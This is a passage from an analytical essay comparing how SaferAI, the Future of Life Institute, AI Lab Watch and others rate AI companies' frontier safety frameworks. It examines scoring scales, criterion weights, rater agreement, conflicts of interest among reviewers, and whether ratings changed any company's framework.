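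| July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | RSP 3; Preparedness Framework 2; Google DeepMind's version 3.1 | B- / C+ | C+ / C | C / C |

Anthropic is first or tied for first in every row, but second place has changed. Google DeepMind was second by one point in 2023. It was also second in SaferAI's 2024 ratings, judging by TIME's July 2025 report that OpenAI had overtaken it. OpenAI has mostly been second since then, though AI Lab Watch still put Google DeepMind ahead.

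The reviews differ far more in the scores they gave than in how they ranked the companies. Anthropic's 82% and 34% are on different scales, since 100% meant covering a government's list in 2023, while for SaferAI it means exemplary risk management by the standards of industries like aviation and nuclear power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave an F to anything under 50%, so every company SaferAI has scored would have failed on their scale. SaferAI called Anthropic's 35% "weak" on the same day that the Future of Life Institute gave the same policy a C. Scores are therefore not comparable between reviews, and the remaining disagreements are about ranking.

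### The framework or the company

Reviewers disagreed in 2025 about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranked higher. In their revised figures, Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They noted that AI Lab Watch had given Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% (the latter a point lower than AI Lab Watch's July category scores imply).

| What the reviewer graded | Meta | Google DeepMind |
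|---|---|---|
| Framework only (Stelling and colleagues) | 21% | 20% |
| Framework only (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) | D+ | D+ |
| Whole company (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) | D (1.06) | C- (1.76) |
| Whole company (AI Lab Watch) | 5% | 20% |

Stelling and colleagues attributed the difference to what each review covers. They read only the frameworks, and Meta's had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that left the company free to decide later. Other reviewers also counted safety research and model cards, and Google DeepMind has much more of both than Meta. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the assessments complement each other.

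The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation. Its panel gave the two frameworks the same grade, and Google DeepMind scored higher overall only when the panel included everything else it graded.

SaferAI's own ratings also changed when it narrowed its scope. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, when SaferAI still counted everything a company had published. By July 2025, Meta had published a framework and SaferAI counted only frameworks. Semafor wrongly described the two rounds as "the same analysis", and readers could easily have concluded that Google DeepMind had become much less careful in nine months.

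Still, Stelling and colleagues are generous in saying that Meta "outperforms" Google DeepMind, since Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. Their finding that the two frameworks are about equally good and AI Lab Watch's finding that one company was doing four times as much as the other could easily both be true.

### Which version

SaferAI's first ratings and the Future of Life Institute's first index came out ten weeks apart, and Anthropic replaced its policy in between, so the two reviews covered different policies. The mismatch is worse today, because SaferAI's 34% is for a policy in which Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, and the Institute's B- is for one without that promise. The Institute lists SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026, so SaferAI may have newer scores than those in the paper.

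Small edits to a framework can also affect its rating. TIME reported that Anthropic changed its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models in 2025, dropping a commitment to address insider threats by the time it released models of that capability. Siméon Campos of SaferAI called this "very bad process" and gave it as one reason for Anthropic's lower score. The edit probably did lower the score, but SaferAI also changed its rating method, so it is unclear by how much.

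Reviewers now also have to choose between two Anthropic documents, because in December 2025 the company published a second policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the RSP because it was more comprehensive. A reviewer interested in what Anthropic has told regulators might reasonably choose the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Criteria and weights

Reviewers start from different ideas of what a framework is for. METR described what companies were already doing, while SaferAI borrowed from industries with decades of practice in managing risk. These approaches can conflict, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that new AI safety practices are often "misaligned with, or may undermine" established risk management. OpenAI's framework, for instance, includes the accountability element METR describes, but SaferAI scored OpenAI zero on both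 having an executive in charge of risk and conducting internal audits.

Reviewers have to weight their criteria as well as choose them. The table gives the revised scores from Stelling and colleagues, who weight their four dimensions equally, followed by totals recalculated with other weights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% |
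| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| **Total with equal weights** | **34.3%** | **33.3%** | **20.5%** |
| **Governance 10%, the others 30% each** | **31.3%** | **32.9%** | **22.2%** |
| **Analysis 40%, the others 20% each** | **31.6%** | **32.2%** | **20.6%** |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic in both alternatives. It trails by 14 points on governance but leads by an average of 3.3 points on the other three dimensions. The two companies tie when governance counts for 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 14), or about 19%, of the total, and OpenAI ranks first when it counts for less.

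Both alternatives are plausible, since in 2024 SaferAI left out governance and considered the dimension that includes risk tolerance the most important. If it had kept that priority and given the dimension a 40% weight, OpenAI's framework would have ranked first in 2025.

The order of Meta and Google DeepMind is just as sensitive to the weighting. Google DeepMind moves ahead of Meta if risk treatment counts for more than about 32% of the total and the other three categories share the rest equally.

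Google DeepMind's place behind Anthropic and OpenAI is much firmer. It doesn't beat either of them on any of SaferAI's four dimensions, so no choice of weights could lift it above third. SaferAI's weighting therefore doesn't explain why other reviews rank it second.

In the 2024 index, OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.10 points on frameworks but trailed by an average of 0.30 on the other five domains, so it would have ranked higher overall only if frameworks had counted for about three-quarters of the grade.

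### Vague promises

Frameworks contain many sentences that a company could satisfy by doing nothing. The reviewers treat them in different ways:

- **Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues:** a practice that a company "maybe" met earned half the points.
- **METR:** a vague passage could count as having the element, the same as a firm one.
- **SaferAI:** "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".
- **AI Lab Watch:** the scores are mostly for what a company has done, so a promise is worth little.
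- **Future of Life Institute:** each reviewer decides.

A company that writes cautiously and then does good work will therefore do better with AI Lab Watch than with SaferAI. Google DeepMind roughly fits this description. Campos told TIME that the company scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments.

SaferAI's rule is sensible, but hard to apply consistently. Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. Stelling and colleagues quote this phrase as an example of the discretionary wording that put Google DeepMind behind Meta. Elsewhere, they quote the same sentence as the most explicit commitment by any company to check that its safeguards still work, and score it 50%. Meta also got 50% on that criterion, so the phrase can't have put Google DeepMind behind Meta there.

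Something similar happened with halting development. In the revised edition, OpenAI's promise to stop developing a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards scored 50%, the same as xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. OpenAI fairly lost marks for not mentioning the withdrawal of a model already in use, but a reader could not tell from the scores that only OpenAI had promised to stop development.

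Those scores had also changed. In the first edition Meta got 75% for halting and OpenAI 25%, and in the revised edition both got 50%, although OpenAI's text was the same. Halting makes up about 13% of the dimension on risk analysis, so a change of 25 points should move the dimension by about three points. Meta's score for the dimension fell by three points and OpenAI's rose by three. The change to Meta's halting score therefore accounts for about half of the drop in its overall lead over Google DeepMind, from just over two points to less than one.

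### Would other raters agree?

None of the reviews appears to have published a test of agreement between its raters, though one would not be hard to run. Two people could score the same framework separately, and someone could compare their scores before the two discussed them.

Most of the data on disagreements between individual reviewers is not public. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues put their scoring spreadsheet online so that readers could try different scores, but SaferAI's researchers settled their differences before publishing. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank about companies they might work with.

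The first and revised editions of SaferAI's paper each score twelve companies on four dimensions. Of those 48 scores, 39 stayed the same and none changed by more than four points. That is reassuring, although the team was checking its own work, and people tend to agree with their earlier judgments. The changes also suggest that a gap of three or four points between two companies on one dimension could disappear if they were scored again.

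The other comparison is closer to a real test, because in late 2025 SaferAI and the Institute's panel graded the same versions of the same three frameworks. The panel also used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. SaferAI put Google DeepMind 13 points behind OpenAI, while the panel gave all three companies a C+. Letter grades hide small differences, and the panel could give more weight to whatever it thought mattered most. Even so, SaferAI saw a large gap where the panel saw almost none, so sharing indicators was not enough to make them agree.

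Anthropic's rise from D+ to B- could be partly due to changes in who was grading. Four of the seven reviewers from 2024 (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) were also on the panel in 2026, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably influence assessments" and that letting reviewers choose their own weights may cause inconsistencies.

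Better-trained raters would still disagree in places, because some of the vagueness is in the frameworks themselves. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, described six basic problems with using the frameworks to govern catastrophic risk. One is that Anthropic's ASLs are open-ended, which makes it uncertain what the policy will require. Kasirzadeh recommended revising the frameworks substantially, with help from a wider range of experts on what a catastrophe is and how one might happen; adding other kinds of risk management alongside them; and making them part of regulation.

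Kasirzadeh was criticising the companies, but the same problem affects the people who rate them. If a future level is supposed to have suitable safeguards under a policy that does not define the level, one rater might give credit for planning ahead, and another might give none because there is nothing to assess. Both would have read the text correctly. They could discuss it until they agreed on a number, but the number would mainly reflect their scoring convention and would show readers very little about how safe the company is.

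### How independent are the reviews?

Anthropic's run of first places is weaker evidence than it would be if nine groups had reached their verdicts independently. The verdicts came from only four groups, which share people, criteria and evidence.

| Person or group | Ties |
|---|---|
| METR | Helped Anthropic with its first policy; its work helped to shape the framework section of the 2024 index |
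| SaferAI | Helped G42 write its framework; supplied indicators and evidence for later editions of the index |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | Co-wrote the 2023 review; ran AI Lab Watch, whose list of safety research the index uses |
| Jonas Schuett, now Freund | Commented on the 2023 review; co-wrote GovAI's rubric; led earlier research that SaferAI's criteria draw on |
| Yoshua Bengio | Endorsed SaferAI's 2024 ratings; served on the 2024 panel |
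| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Wrote the paper on measurement; served on the 2024 panel two months later |
| Robert Trager | Directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and has a post at GovAI; joined the 2026 panel |

The tie between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute matters most. In its July 2025 edition, the Institute said that its framework domain "imports" SaferAI's assessment. The two organisations published on the same day, and Semafor reported that SaferAI's findings aligned with the Institute's, but on the frameworks they were almost bound to. By 2026 the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left all the scoring to its own panel. This is better, though reviewers who start from the same quotations are still likely to notice the same things.

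Reviews that share people sometimes reach different verdicts. One of Stein-Perlman's two projects places Google DeepMind well ahead of OpenAI, while the other places them level, and the panel disagreed with SaferAI about Google DeepMind in December 2025. Qualified reviewers with no ties would also be hard to find, because few people have studied these documents closely.

SaferAI's work for G42 is a more ordinary conflict of interest, which Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. G42 came third, at 24%, with scores of 90% for its risk committee, its external audits and its protection of staff who speak up. No other company scored above 25% on having a risk committee. The scoring may have been honest, since a company that gets help from its future assessor ought to score well. But its third place is better evidence that G42 was willing to take SaferAI's advice than that the advice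 is right.

Other disclosures vary. Chow reported that SaferAI's main funders in 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute published short biographies of its reviewers, which show that Kasirzadeh had worked at Google and interned at DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave readers less information. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's 2025 scorecard, one reader had thought Stein-Perlman worked at Anthropic.

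A broader worry is that the reviewers and Anthropic share an outlook. One supporter of AI Lab Watch wrote that people concerned about extreme risks from AI are often accused of preferring Anthropic for social reasons, and thought the accusation had some merit. Many of the reviewers are such people, and one of the reviewing organisations helped Anthropic write its first policy, so the policy very likely suited the reviewers' tastes.

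Some of the evidence for Anthropic doesn't depend on reviewers' judgment. In 2024 its models had the best results on the safety benchmarks in the index, and reviewers can check whether it has published a policy or appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer. These facts support its overall lead more than its lead on frameworks, which fell to one point in SaferAI's revised figures.

### What the companies said

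The companies have said very little in public about their ratings. The fullest reply came in July 2025, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports by SaferAI and the Institute "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" or all the industry's benchmarks. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

Google DeepMind's complaint was justified against SaferAI, which had deliberately ignored everything outside the framework. It is much weaker against the Institute, which read research papers and model cards and sent the company a list of questions that Google DeepMind had not answered.

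In the same article, Campos called Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". The criticism was reasonable, but under SaferAI's own rules the failure should not have affected the score, because SaferAI had stopped counting model cards. A reader of the article could easily have thought that it did affect the score.

Companies have responded more through the Institute's survey. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024 but answered in the summer of 2025. By 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) were also answering, while xAI had stopped. The Institute gives credit for taking part, which suggests that companies care somewhat about the grade, at least when they can improve it by filling out a form.

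### Did a rating change a framework?

Campos told Chow that the ratings might pressure companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also warn that a company might make strong commitments mainly to look good.

xAI is the most tempting example, because it published a draft framework within five months of its zero from SaferAI. But it had already promised in Seoul to write one. The rating may have hurried it along, though nobody has produced evidence of that.

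xAI's next steps were less encouraging. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised it to bring the draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. The final version, published in August, dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

G42's framework is the only clear case of a reviewer changing what a company wrote, and SaferAI did that by helping with the drafting.

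Companies had reasons besides ratings to rewrite their frameworks. Several published fuller versions by 2026, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, and that probably concerns companies more than the difference between a C and a C+.

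The requests reviewers have repeated most often are a better test, because companies have had years to act on them. By late 2025, none of the twelve companies had the numerical risk tolerance that SaferAI wanted, and by 2026 four of them had weakened or dropped the pause commitments that the 2024 panel wanted to be firmer.

One of the oldest complaints is that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI kept that provision when it rewrote its framework in 2025. In July 2026, the Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to end its leadership's power to override the group.
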